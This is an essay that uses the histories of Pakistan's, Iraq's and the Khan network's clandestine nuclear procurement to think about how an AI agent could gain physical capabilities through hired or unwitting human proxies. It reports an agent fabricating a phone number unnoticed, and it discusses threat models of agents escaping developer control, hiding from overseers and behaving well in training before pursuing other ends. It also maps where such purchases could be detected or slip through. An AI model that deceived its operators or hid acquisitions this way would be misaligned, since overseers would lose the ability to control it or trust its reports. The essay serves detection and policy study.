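# What clandestine proliferation networks reveal about AI acquiring physical capabilities through human proxies

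## Why an AI without a body would need people, and what smuggling cases can show

Clandestine proliferation networks are chains of companies, brokers and recruited individuals that buy weapons-related goods for a state or group that cannot buy them openly. Pakistan built an early one in the 1970s to equip a uranium enrichment plant. It grew into the Khan network, which later sold to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Other governments and some private groups have since bought goods in similar ways. Investigators exposed many of these networks, and the resulting court files and inspection reports describe how the buying worked and how it was discovered.

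An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using software, accounts and messages. It can plan a purchase, write to suppliers and, with access to an account, pay them, but somebody else has to sign for the parcel, collect the keys to a rented room or run the machine. An AI system that sought equipment against the wishes of its user or developer, or against the law, would therefore need people to act for it. Those people would deal with the same kinds of seller, bank and customs officer that smugglers have dealt with for fifty years, so past smuggling cases are relevant to whether anyone would notice the attempt.

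Two terms used to describe smuggling networks apply to AI with little change. The principal is the state, group, person or AI system that an acquisition is really for. A human proxy is a person who acts in the physical world for a principal, whether or not they know who the principal is.

### What software cannot do for itself

Physical capability means having the use of equipment, materials, premises and labour. Labour includes both manual work and tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Without that knowledge, a delivered machine may sit idle.

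AI agents already buy labour in small amounts. Semafor reported in February 2026 that RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people, carried more than 11,000 job ads, and that an agent helping to run a convention had paid someone to deliver beer after supplies ran low. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a legal paper on agents that commission crimes, points out that an agent gains whatever abilities the hired person has, including checking whether food smells bad. Krook writes that earlier researchers had assumed physical tasks were beyond AI agents or would have to wait for advanced robots. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) contrasts the ease of hiring through these marketplaces with the slow, personal channels attackers have traditionally had to use to find accomplices.

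In Scientific American in May 2025, a team at RAND, an American research organisation, listed four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. These included control over key physical systems and the ability to persuade humans to help and to hide its actions for long enough. The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), however, suggests that human helpers might not stay necessary. It compares an AI loose in the world to a rogue state and cites North Korea's thefts of cryptocurrency, but it also says such an AI might take over robots instead, though it calls those robots rudimentary. Signatures, leases and deliveries still mostly involve people, and smuggling cases can help us understand an AI that depends on them.

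### Three situations that are easy to confuse

In the simplest situation, a human principal uses an AI agent as a quick assistant to buy things. Krook finds the law fairly straightforward in this case, since a user who intends and orders a crime is liable even if someone else performs the last act. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control, excludes this situation on the grounds that the threat comes from the human.

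It is harder to say who the principal is when an agent exceeds its instructions, because the user supplied the goal and the money but never wanted the result. Krook imagines a user who asks an agent to make lots of money and comes back to find a working pyramid scheme, with people hired online to set up the company and organise its meetings. Real examples are milder. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers had an agent build an app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which it did with one unnecessary human intervention and at a cost of about $1,000. The agent also gave a made-up phone number when it could have asked its operators for the right one, and nobody noticed until they went through the logs afterwards. Krook worries that nobody would be criminally liable when an agent exceeds its instructions. Detection looks more promising, because a user who discovers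 an unwanted purchase has good reason to report it and probably holds the account records.

An agent may also act against its developer. Bollinger and colleagues define this threat as an agent that escapes its developer's control and accumulates resources, including labour and physical infrastructure as well as computing power and money. With no person at the top of the chain, investigators would have no associates to question, though they might, at least early on, trace the system back to the laboratory that trained it. When the study appeared in June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed real-world incident on which to test their methods.

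The case for taking that last situation seriously rests partly on argument and partly on tests of component abilities. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, collects the main arguments, including that a model could behave well during training to win trust, then pursue other ends once deployed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists delegating tasks and hiding behaviour from overseers among the abilities relevant to loss of control. Delegation is also an ordinary office skill that developers are building agents to be good at.

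Bollinger and colleagues mention hybrids of these situations, such as an authorised system that starts acquiring resources nobody authorised. A supplier who receives an order by email would see little difference between any of these situations. The supplier can check whether the order makes sense in every case, but checking who ultimately wants the goods may lead to a criminal, a confused customer or no human at all.

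### How a controlled purchase works

Most trade needs no permission, but export controls are laws that require a licence before listed goods or knowledge leave a country. The lists cover weapons and dual-use goods, such as carbon fibre and machine tools, which have both civilian uses and uses in weapons programmes. A catch-all control extends the requirement to unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects that they will be used for weapons.

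A purchase begins with an enquiry, often an email asking for a price. The supplier's sales staff see a company name, a product and perhaps a stated purpose. They cannot see who is behind the customer, but they know their product and who normally buys it. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers controls on dual-use exports, bases its advice to companies on that knowledge. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* lists "red flags", such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, or a customer wanting a machine without being familiar with what it does. Without red flags, a seller may generally rely on the buyer's account. If one appears, the seller must ask about the use, the user and the destination, and must drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS if the answers do not resolve the concern. Companies may not avoid this duty by telling their staff not to ask,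 which BIS calls self-blinding and usually treats as an aggravating factor.

For many controlled goods, the next document is an end-user statement. The end user is whoever will finally possess and use the goods. Under the UK government's *End-user undertaking (EUU) form guidance*, updated in July 2025, the end user fills in the form, and a person with authority to sign for that organisation signs and dates it. A dealer buying for stock, with no customer yet, completes it instead. The exporter then submits the form with the licence application within six months of the signature, and the details in the two must match. Software can fill in the form, but an AI principal would still need a named official to sign it and answer for its contents.

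The licensing officer sees more of the transaction on paper than anyone else: the goods, the quantity, the declared user and the parties in between. But the officer normally has only a description to rely on, and can ask for more information or refuse the application.

A bank sees the payer, the payee, the amount and the stated reason for a transfer, but not the goods. Banks carry out know-your-customer checks to establish who a customer is, which for a company can mean finding the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Guidance to Financial Institutions on Best Practices*, US officials recommend that banks make these checks before taking on a customer and regularly afterwards, review transactions for red flags, and carry out real-time screening. In *Illicit Trade Networks*, a collection of cases from the Institute for Science and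 International Security in Washington, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2020) still rated financing as one of the harder parts of an illicit purchase to detect, because a false reason for a payment can look the same as a true one.

Shippers and customs officers, by contrast, see the crate and its declared description, route and address, but may know little about the negotiation behind it. BIS's warning signs at this stage include packaging that does not suit the stated method of shipment, a route that makes no sense for the product, and a freight company as the final destination.

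The goods are delivered to the consignee, which the UK guidance defines as the first recipient abroad and which may not be the end user. The supplier may learn nothing more about where the goods go unless the machine needs installation, training or repair, in which case a technician may visit and see the building where it is kept. This helps explain why BIS treats a customer who declines routine installation as a warning sign.

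Each of these steps is a chokepoint, a stage that the acquisition has to pass through and where someone can check it. The salesman has the technical knowledge, the bank has the ownership records and the customs officer has the goods, but they work for different organisations and seldom share information.

### Hidden buyers and partly informed helpers

Illicit procurement works by putting people between the supplier and the principal. An intermediary is any broker, trader, shipper or company in that position. A front company presents itself as an ordinary customer while buying for someone else. An insider is a person with trusted access to a supplier, laboratory or firm who uses it for an outside principal. Albright and colleagues describe networks in which the procurement experts at the centre rarely contact the supplier, leaving that to business, finance and logistics people on the outside.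 They also note that, unlike a drug network, which can run its own trade from end to end, a buyer of specialised equipment has to enter a legitimate market and deal with companies that keep records and expect ordinary payment.

The best reason for using smuggling cases to think about AI is that the principal stays out of sight, the people in between may know only part of the purpose, and the goods pass through markets that someone already watches. An AI that wanted a particular machine would probably have to get it from the same few manufacturers as the smugglers did. The comparison is weaker for ordinary tools and rented rooms, because hardly anybody watches those.

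Helpers vary greatly in how much they know. A witting proxy knows that the purchase is illicit, even if they don't know who the principal is, while an unwitting proxy believes the job is ordinary. In *Preventing Illegal Exports*, Albright (2001) gives the example of an American explosives expert who travelled to South Africa to demonstrate software to a civilian company. The expert did not know that the audience included a member of the country's nuclear weapons programme, which was the real customer.

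Criminal law has long recognised the "innocent agent", someone who carries out a harmful act without knowing what it is. Krook recalls an old English case in which a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, because she was an innocent agent. Many people fall between the innocent and the complicit because they suspect something and prefer not to ask. Albright and colleagues find them throughout the smuggling trade, and Krook thinks such wilful ignorance could be enough for guilt.

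Whether a proxy knows about the scheme affects detection as much as blame. A witting proxy can inform on the scheme but also has a motive to destroy records. An unwitting one has no reason to hide an invoice and may freely tell an investigator about the job, the payment and the contact's messages, but may not know that the contact was software.

### What the known cases leave out

The public record consists mostly of networks that someone caught or whose members talked. It can show how detection happened but not how often it failed, because unnoticed purchases leave no case file. This selection bias affects nearly every historical claim about smuggling.

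Starks (2024), in *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, made the most systematic attempt to count smuggling cases. Starks coded 816 documents on export violations released by the US Commerce Department, covering 2007 to 2022, and identified 1,397 routes, each defined as one kind of item taking one path to its destination. Starks calls illicit trade a "hidden population" whose true size is unknown, so nobody can say how well the sample represents it. Cases are missing because the authorities never detect them, governments withhold the details, or a prosecution fails. Some of the recorded violators did not know they were breaking the law, and in certain cases the importer had deliberately misled them.

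About 70 per cent of the routes in the dataset ran directly from the United States to the final country. Only 39 passed through two other countries, and none through more. The figures can't show whether most smuggling is that simple or whether the dataset is biased towards simple routes because those are the ones that get caught. Only 72 of the 1,397 routes involved software or technical knowledge, but this may also reflect what gets caught, since regulators have fewer chances to spot an emailed file than a crate.

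Geography also skews the evidence. Starks could use only American cases because other governments publish so little. One European Commission report counted 78 breaches, seven of them with criminal penalties, but gave too little detail to code. Albright and colleagues cite a 2019 index of 200 countries and territories, about 120 of which had no general export controls, so smugglers there had no such law to break.

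The record of exposed cases is also incomplete. In 2008 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of sixteen people and companies over electronics allegedly sent to Iran through Dubai and Malaysia. Albright and colleagues note that the indictment leaves it unclear whether the goods in some of the transactions arrived. The United States had reportedly learned of the main Dubai trading company in March 2005, but the Emirati authorities didn't close it until two years later, when the business was already moving to Malaysia. As of 2020 none of the accused was known to have faced trial, so no court had tested the prosecutors' account.

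Iraq comes closest to an exception. Albright wrote in 2001 that, among countries that had illicitly sought nuclear weapons, only Iraq had described its buying methods in detail, and it did so because the UN Security Council forced it to dismantle its weapons programmes after the Gulf War. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors obtained Iraq's account and checked it against records from suppliers, trade authorities and intelligence services. The resulting record covers both the buyer's and the sellers' sides, and it does not depend on customs officers having caught each purchase.

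## 1972 to 1991: Pakistan and Iraq buy weapons technology in Europe and North America

Unlike Iraq, Pakistan never gave inspectors an account of its purchases, so their history comes from declassified cables, answers in parliament and Dutch inquiries that conflict on several points. It begins with an insider, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in the Netherlands and Belgium. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium in gas centrifuges. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that fuels reactors and, at higher purity, bombs.

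### Khan's access at FDO

Within a week of starting his job, Khan visited Urenco's plant at Almelo. He had no official clearance, but his employers agreed to the visit, and he went back many times, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Late that year, the Dutch partner in Urenco gave him documents on advanced German centrifuges to translate, and he had them to himself for 16 days.

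Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he kept asking about technical matters outside his own work. Officials at Almelo asked FDO to take him back to Amsterdam. Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that his neighbours told the security service that a black Mercedes with diplomatic plates often stopped at his house. FDO moved him off enrichment work in October 1975. He left for Pakistan on 15 December, before the inquiry was finished.

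What Khan took with him is still disputed. Laufer lists copied centrifuge blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, the Dutch economics minister, told the Dutch lower house in January 2006 that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only contacts with Urenco's suppliers and knowledge of them. Farah Karimi, a Green MP, objected that inspectors in Iran had found drawings that supposedly matched the Dutch ones. The evidence seems to favor Karimi, since Pakistan's first working centrifuge was adapted from a German design that Khan had handled. But the supplier contacts, which nobody disputes, mattered at least as much for the purchasing that followed.

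### The photographer's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, became suspicious while Khan still worked there. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), the Dutch interior ministry's review of how the authorities treated Veerman, reconstructs the dates. In mid-1975 Khan asked Veerman to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. That year Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary about a foreign colleague. He called the second time because nothing had come of the first call. The ministry could not establish whether he named Khan. He did not make a full report to the parent company's directors and an officer of the BVD, the Dutch security service, until September 1976, nine months after Khan had left.

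In mid-1977 Khan wrote from Pakistan to ask Veerman for photographs of secret material, and Veerman showed the letter to FDO's management. Veerman later told the BVD that a director had asked him for the letter several times and had said it would be better to burn it, because it could endanger FDO if the police got it. Veerman refused to hand it over. FDO applied to dismiss him that October, citing a lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The BVD did not interview him again until July 1979, nearly three years after his full report.

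In 2020 the Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded that Veerman's dismissal was probably connected to his warnings. The interior minister's *Beslissing op klacht*, a ruling issued after Veerman's death on his complaint against the security service, praised him for speaking up but found no evidence that the government had acted improperly.

The case reopened in 1979 because the German broadcaster ZDF exposed it, according to *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an account by the SP, a left-wing Dutch party. An official inquiry followed. The Dutch parliament saw an adapted version of the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005) in 1980, but ministers withheld the original for another 25 years. On 29 January 1980, according to Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, the MP Tam Dalyell asked why the Dutch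 had left their partners uninformed for "four long years". Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, called the affair "an appalling breach of security".

Almelo's staff, the BVD and Veerman had all noticed something odd by the end of 1975, but the only response was to change Khan's job. Veerman saw more than the others because Khan had tried to recruit him, but he had to report it to an employer that had a reason to keep it quiet. If an AI agent worked through a laboratory employee, that employee's colleagues might be in much the same position.

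### Inverters from Swindon

Pakistan started buying before Khan left. Laufer writes that in August 1975 S. A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, approached a Dutch company for inverters. An inverter controls the speed of a motor by changing the frequency of its electric current. Centrifuge plants need inverters, but many other factories also use them.

British officials knew of a similar approach to Emerson, an American-owned manufacturer in Swindon, by 4 September. Dutch officials raised it in October 1975 on the margins of a Urenco security meeting, and nobody proposed further action. *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), an online summary of a British government letter, records the reasons. The inverter was unclassified, so it did not point to a leak from the Netherlands. It also had plenty of other uses, and governments did not yet regard Pakistan as a "sensitive"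 country. This reasoning was sound enough for the inverter alone, but FDO moved Khan off enrichment work the same month, and apparently nobody connected the two.

By 1976 some officials correctly suspected that Emerson's inverters were for a centrifuge plant, according to a British note attached to Locke (1978), *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, a State Department memorandum. The named destination was an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Officials could find no British law that would stop the export, so they let it go ahead.

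Emerson then received a second enquiry, and in March 1978 Britain asked Washington whether inverters fell under the "trigger list" of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries. Members could sell goods on that list only if the buyer accepted international inspection. Locke thought inverters might be within the spirit of the list if not the letter, and told the British that the United States had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges. The memorandum is dated 28 March. According to Laufer, Khan's plant at Kahuta enriched uranium for the first time a week later, on 4 April.

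The affair became public through Frank Allaun, a backbench Labour MP. On 21 July 1978 he asked in Parliament about TEAM, a German company that was buying inverters for Pakistan (Hansard, 21 July 1978). Five days later the trade secretary told him that Emerson would have needed a licence only if its goods had been on the control list (Hansard, 26 July 1978). A shipment left Tilbury docks in August. *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises the government's assurance that the shipment contained an ordinary power supply system for industry and commerce and had nothing to do with the contract in question.

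Emerson meanwhile refused to give up the new contract, worth £1.25 million for 12 large inverters, according to *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023). *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a letter in which someone inside government also objected to controls, arguing that officials would have to judge the end use of a common industrial product, that British firms would break contracts, and that Pakistan could buy elsewhere after a short delay. Ministers went ahead anyway, and from 9 November 1978 anyone exporting inverters of the relevant type needed a licence. Britain later extended the controls to parts.

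Allaun raised the subject again in July 1979, saying that the August shipment had proved relevant to the weapons programme after all and that a third of the order had left before the ban. Cecil Parkinson, a trade minister in the new government, replied that he could not account for a decision made under the previous one (Hansard, 9 July 1979). The remaining inverters were finished and still in the factory, and Allaun asked how the government would stop an intermediary from exporting them (Hansard, 11 July 1979).

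Allaun later told the Commons that Pakistan had deceived Britain by pretending the inverters were for a textile mill. It may have deceived ministers, but the 1976 suspicions suggest that it did not deceive all their officials. The ban came 38 months after the first British minute, and for most of that time Britain had a fair idea of the problem but no rule to deal with it.

### Asking other governments to stop selling

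A British ban could do little while other countries still sold inverters. In November 1978 Britain asked the main suppliers to adopt similar controls, and the United States sent its own warning to 12 governments. The National Security Archive (2011), a Washington research group that obtained the cables, reports mixed responses. The Dutch foreign minister was wholly cooperative, while British diplomats suspected that Sweden wanted more specific information before it would act. A West German diplomat doubted the suspicions about Pakistan's intentions and considered his country's controls "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already made significant purchases there.

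By August 1981 the United States had sent about 300 such protests. Richard Williamson, an official at the US arms control agency, judged them "relatively successful" against the enrichment programme. He credited them with stopping centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and most of an order of bellows, another centrifuge part, from France. His own agency had taken part in the work he was assessing. The CIA had been less optimistic in December 1978, when it warned that Pakistan might still obtain the main missing components. By then, probably no one could have hoped to do more than delay the programme.

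Even a direct warning could fail to stop a supplier. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable by the US Embassy in The Hague, reports that Van Doorne Transmissie, a firm in Tilburg, supplied 6,200 hard steel tubes to Pakistan in 1976, on an order that came through the Pakistani embassy in Bonn. The economics ministry maintained that the firm kept exporting despite spoken and written warnings. The manager said the firm had acted openly and had not realised it needed a licence until September 1979, when customs sent back some 300 tubes at Schiphol airport. The firm also said it stopped exporting after customs officers found a shipping document that did not match the contents of the crates. The ministry reprimanded the customs service for negligence. The official Dutch report left out the supplier's name, but a law student in Tilburg found it and published it in the university newspaper.

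### Reasons of state

Some of the inaction was deliberate. The United States cut off economic and military aid to Pakistan in April 1979, after it learned about Kahuta. Then Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December, and Washington needed Pakistan as a partner in the war against them. When Allaun asked in January 1980 whether Britain should be selling arms to Pakistan, Thatcher answered that the country was "right in the front line now".

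Washington knew about the purchases because American intelligence kept watching them through the 1980s. In July 1982 it sent General Vernon Walters to confront Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, in secret, because publicity could have put US aid to Pakistan at risk, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) reports that one US arms control official thought the State Department might have influenced the outcome of a Pakistani smuggler's trial for fear of upsetting relations. This is one official's suspicion, but it is consistent with the secrecy of Walters's mission.

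It is less clear whether American pressure also protected Khan. Laufer states that US intelligence officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so that the Americans could keep monitoring him. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, gave a similar explanation in 2005, but the justice minister at the time said he knew of no source that supported it. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. He won on appeal in 1985 because he had never received a proper summons, and prosecutors did not bring the case again. The criminal file might have settled whether American pressure protected him, but it has disappeared. Archive inspectors thought someone had probably destroyed it under the normal rules, though they could not rule out that a borrower had never returned it.

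### Iraq buys into its suppliers

Iraq started a secret effort to enrich uranium in 1981 and began serious work on centrifuges later in the decade. Albright writes that its engineers knew they could not make the parts accurately enough, so they planned to buy components for 50 centrifuges from Europe, along with the equipment and materials to make more in Iraq. Iraq did much of the buying through state bodies, including the Nassr General Establishment, an arms complex north of Baghdad. The Iraqi commercial attaché in Bonn coordinated purchases in Europe.

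A contract could be very large for the firm that received it. In 1987 Nassr gave H&H Metalform, a German firm of seven people, a contract worth 27.4 million marks for machines to make missile tubes. The firm's total sales in 1984 had been about one million marks. When banks refused to finance the work, Nassr lent the money itself and took half the company for ten years. H&H later acted as the Iraqis' agent for other purchases and introduced them to German centrifuge experts. Anyone who read the firm's accounts would have noticed a sudden contract of that size from a single foreign arms complex.

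Iraq also needed people who had built centrifuges before, and foreign specialists helped it obtain designs. Karl Heinz Schaab, one of the German experts, included a highly sensitive carbon-fibre rotor among the products he showed a visiting Iraqi delegation. He later agreed to program a machine for winding such rotors and expected to spend several weeks in Iraq doing it. The machine never arrived because of the sanctions imposed after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, not because of export licensing or customs checks.

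Sellers were often the first to suspect something. When the attaché in Bonn asked German companies about equipment for making bomb components, they replied with so many technical questions and remarks about licences that he told Baghdad to send its own experts. Khidir Hamza, who then ran the weapons design work, brought a team to Germany in August 1987. He stayed out of sight because he had represented Iraq at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). His aides told two companies, Degussa and Leybold, that they wanted a foundry for tungsten. Hamza later said that the companies' representatives made it clear they knew the purpose was not peaceful and offered to help with cover stories, though this is only the buyer's account. Iraq eventually declined the bid of about $120 million. The episode shows how hard it was for an intermediary to answer a knowledgeable supplier without involving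 the principal's own people.

In 1989, twenty-two members of Iraq's centrifuge programme attended a training course at Interatom, a German company that built enrichment equipment for Urenco, and hid their purpose. An Interatom official grew suspicious of their questions and raised it with one of the Iraqis' leaders, who told his colleagues to be more careful.

In Britain, even the government knew that machine tools exported to Iraq were likely to have military uses. Matrix Churchill, a machine tool maker in Coventry, was among the companies that received Iraqi drawings of centrifuge parts. Three of its executives went on trial in 1992 over exports to Iraq, and the case collapsed after Alan Clark, a former trade minister, admitted in court that the government had known of the machines' likely uses. Sir Richard Scott's official inquiry found in 1996 that ministers had relaxed the guidelines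 on such exports without telling Parliament.

Throughout the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq to check that the nuclear material it had declared was still where it should be, and it was. They had no routine right to search other buildings or to ask what Iraq was importing. They uncovered a large enrichment effort and work on a bomb only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far stronger powers, and by then some of the sellers had had doubts for four years.

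### Longer lists, catch-all rules and wider inspections

Albright observes that Western governments closed particular loopholes only after a major scandal. For example, in 1978 Britain wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to cover dual-use goods, but the group did not agree to a dual-use list until 1992, after Iraq's purchases had become widely known.

A control list covers only the goods that somebody has thought to put on it. The Dutch had already had this problem with the steel tubes. A Dutch energy official told the American embassy in 1980 that tubing did not generally need a licence, but that traders were expected to recognise a possible nuclear use and apply for one anyway. He admitted that it would be hard to prove what the firm had known. Catch-all controls made that expectation a legal duty. The United States announced such rules in December 1990, four months after the invasion of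 Kuwait, and the European Union included a catch-all clause in its first dual-use regulation in 1994.

Rules of this kind usually also let the government require a licence for a particular order. If Britain had had that power in 1976, the officials who suspected Emerson's customer could have acted within days. The power would have helped less at Interatom, because the person who noticed told the buyers.

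Inspection rules changed last, in May 1997, when the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which a country can sign on top of its ordinary inspection agreement. A country that signs must declare much more, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts and exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and must give inspectors access to places where no nuclear material is supposed to be. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of enrichment. Signing is voluntary, and Pakistan, Iran and Libya had no such agreement in force while Khan was selling centrifuge technology in the 1990s.

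## 1987 to 2004: the Khan network sells to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Khan was offering to sell centrifuge technology while he was still buying parts for Pakistan. In January 1984 he told a senior Libyan official what it would take to obtain nuclear material, and offered to sell Libya the means to enrich uranium. The official thought the work too demanding for Libya and turned him down, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). Iran became his first major customer in 1987, according to Albright and Hinderstein's *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006). Libya and North Korea followed, and by the late 1990s a customer could order both an enrichment plant and a weapon design.

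### From buying to selling

Khan needed few new people for this business. He already knew companies that could make centrifuge parts and traders who could ship them, and his customers wanted much the same goods as Pakistan had. In a 2005 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Christopher Clary concluded that the selling operation grew out of part of Pakistan's old procurement network, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

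Pakistan also had old centrifuges to get rid of. Its first production model, the P1, had an aluminium rotor, the tube that spins. The later P2 had a rotor of very strong steel and spun faster. By the mid-1990s Pakistan had replaced the P1, and in 1994 or 1995 Khan asked B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, to send two containers of used centrifuges to Iran. Tahir later said the Iranians paid about $3 million in cash, brought in two briefcases. This account comes from a report by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), which relies heavily on Tahir's statements.

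Many of Khan's European and South African associates stayed with him when he moved into exports, according to a dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, quoted by the Independent Institute, an American think tank. They could earn much more from the new customers than they had from Pakistan.

The network also sought buyers. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary claiming to represent Khan offered Iraqi intelligence a weapon design and help with enrichment. Iraq's weapons officials suspected a sting and advised asking for a sample, but the Gulf War began three months later, and they afterwards told inspectors that no sample had arrived. In 1995, UN inspectors found a memo about the offer on a farm belonging to Saddam Hussein's son-in-law. Pakistan and Khan denied any involvement. The IAEA pressed Pakistan and Iraq for an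 explanation, but the matter was unresolved when its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. By then the network had delivered its first centrifuges to Libya.

It is still unclear how far Khan was acting for himself. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes Clary as calling him "largely a free actor", a judgement based partly on who received the money. Albright and Hinderstein report that many experts doubt Khan's claim to have acted alone, and that Pakistan's government is more likely to have known about or approved the sales to North Korea than those to Iran or Libya. If Clary is right, the intermediaries carried on much as before, even though they were now working for a government employee instead of the government itself.

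### The people and the workshops

In 1985 Tahir took over his family's company in Dubai and won contracts to supply air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory in Pakistan, which is how the two met. He also got to know the Europeans who were supplying Khan with centrifuge parts, some of whom had known Khan since his years in the Netherlands. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, had dealt with him since the 1980s. Gotthard Lerch, a German, had worked for a maker of vacuum equipment that, with its sister companies, supplied several secret nuclear programmes. These were old business acquaintances, and a newcomer would have found it hard to assemble such a group quickly.

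The Malaysian police described a loose network with no rigid hierarchy, but President George W. Bush described Tahir as Khan's "deputy, chief financial officer and money launderer", according to Dawn's *N-trading*. Tahir had reason to play down his role when the police questioned him. Even by his own account, though, he arranged shipments, placed orders and attended the meetings with Libya, so he was much more than a shipping agent.

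Libya's main order was for 10,000 P2 centrifuges, each with about a hundred different components, so the network had to obtain roughly a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* (2005) describes how the network divided this work among about half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, supported by suppliers in Europe and a shipping hub in Dubai.

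| Place | Contribution to the Libyan order |
|---|---|
| Malaysia | Stationary aluminium parts, about 15 per cent of all the components |
| Turkey | Motors, power supplies and magnets, using imported pieces |
| South Africa | Equipment for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges and taking it out |
| Spain and Italy | Machine tools and furnaces for a workshop in Libya |
| Dubai | Repackaging and onward shipment |

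The IAEA eventually listed 13 countries where companies or individuals had helped make or ship the equipment. A customs officer in any one of them would have seen only a small part of the order.

The makers varied widely in how much they knew. Johan Meyer of the South African company Tradefin admitted to prosecutors that he had known his equipment was for an enrichment plant. The Malaysian police thought some of the European suppliers had probably guessed. Other makers had no idea, because some of the parts resemble ones used in oil drilling and water treatment.

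Libya had relied on partly informed people before. In 1986, engineers at a company working for a different intermediary designed four nuclear facilities for it. Years later, IAEA inspectors traced some of the engineers, who said they had known the work was secret and the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was. They could still tell the inspectors when the work took place and how detailed it was.

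### The factory in Shah Alam

The Malaysian workshop is the best documented, because the police published an account of it. Scomi Precision Engineering, known as SCOPE, belonged to an oil and gas services group and had about 30 permanent staff in Shah Alam. In 2001 Tahir offered it what looked like a legitimate order for oil and gas components to be delivered to Dubai. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, then $3.4 million.

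Tahir also supplied a technical consultant, Friedrich Tinner's son Urs, who joined full-time in April 2002 and set up the machines. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German company's Singapore subsidiary. The police found no sign that the metal was controlled, and Malaysian law did not control the finished parts. Between December 2002 and August 2003 the factory sent four shipments to a trading company in Dubai.

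The staff noticed that whenever the factory finished a component, Urs Tinner took back his drawings and erased the copies on its computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets, a common worry in engineering, and they believed him. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him. The police also found a delivery note addressed to one Dubai company for goods that Tinner had directed to another. Each of these things had a possible innocent explanation, and nobody at SCOPE seems to have connected them until the police asked.

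The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. That conclusion calls for some caution, because the prime minister's son was the biggest shareholder in the parent group, as Dawn's *malaysia to investigate n related supply* noted at the time. But Albright and Hinderstein, writing from Washington, also thought the owners seemed unaware.

It was hard to tell what the parts were for by looking at them. When the police showed photographs of the seized pieces to Malaysia's nuclear licensing board, its experts said they would need to see much more of the assembly to be certain that the pieces belonged to a centrifuge. A machinist making aluminium rings for Dubai was unlikely to recognise their purpose either.

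### Libya's order and its price

Libya had already agreed to buy centrifuge technology from Khan around 1990, but after receiving some drawings and components, it decided they were not worth the money. A UN embargo in 1992 stopped the remaining deliveries, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai. Iranian scientists later told the IAEA that they had seen some of it there and received part of it, so the network was apparently willing to sell one customer's goods to another.

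Libya tried again in 1995. It received 20 assembled P1 centrifuges in 1997, along with most of the parts for another 200, and two sample P2s in September 2000. It then ordered 5,000 P2s and later raised the order to 10,000. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that the finished plant could have produced enough highly enriched uranium for more than ten weapons a year. The network also agreed to supply 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and a machine workshop so that Libya could make parts itself. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network gave Libya documents on building a nuclear weapon.

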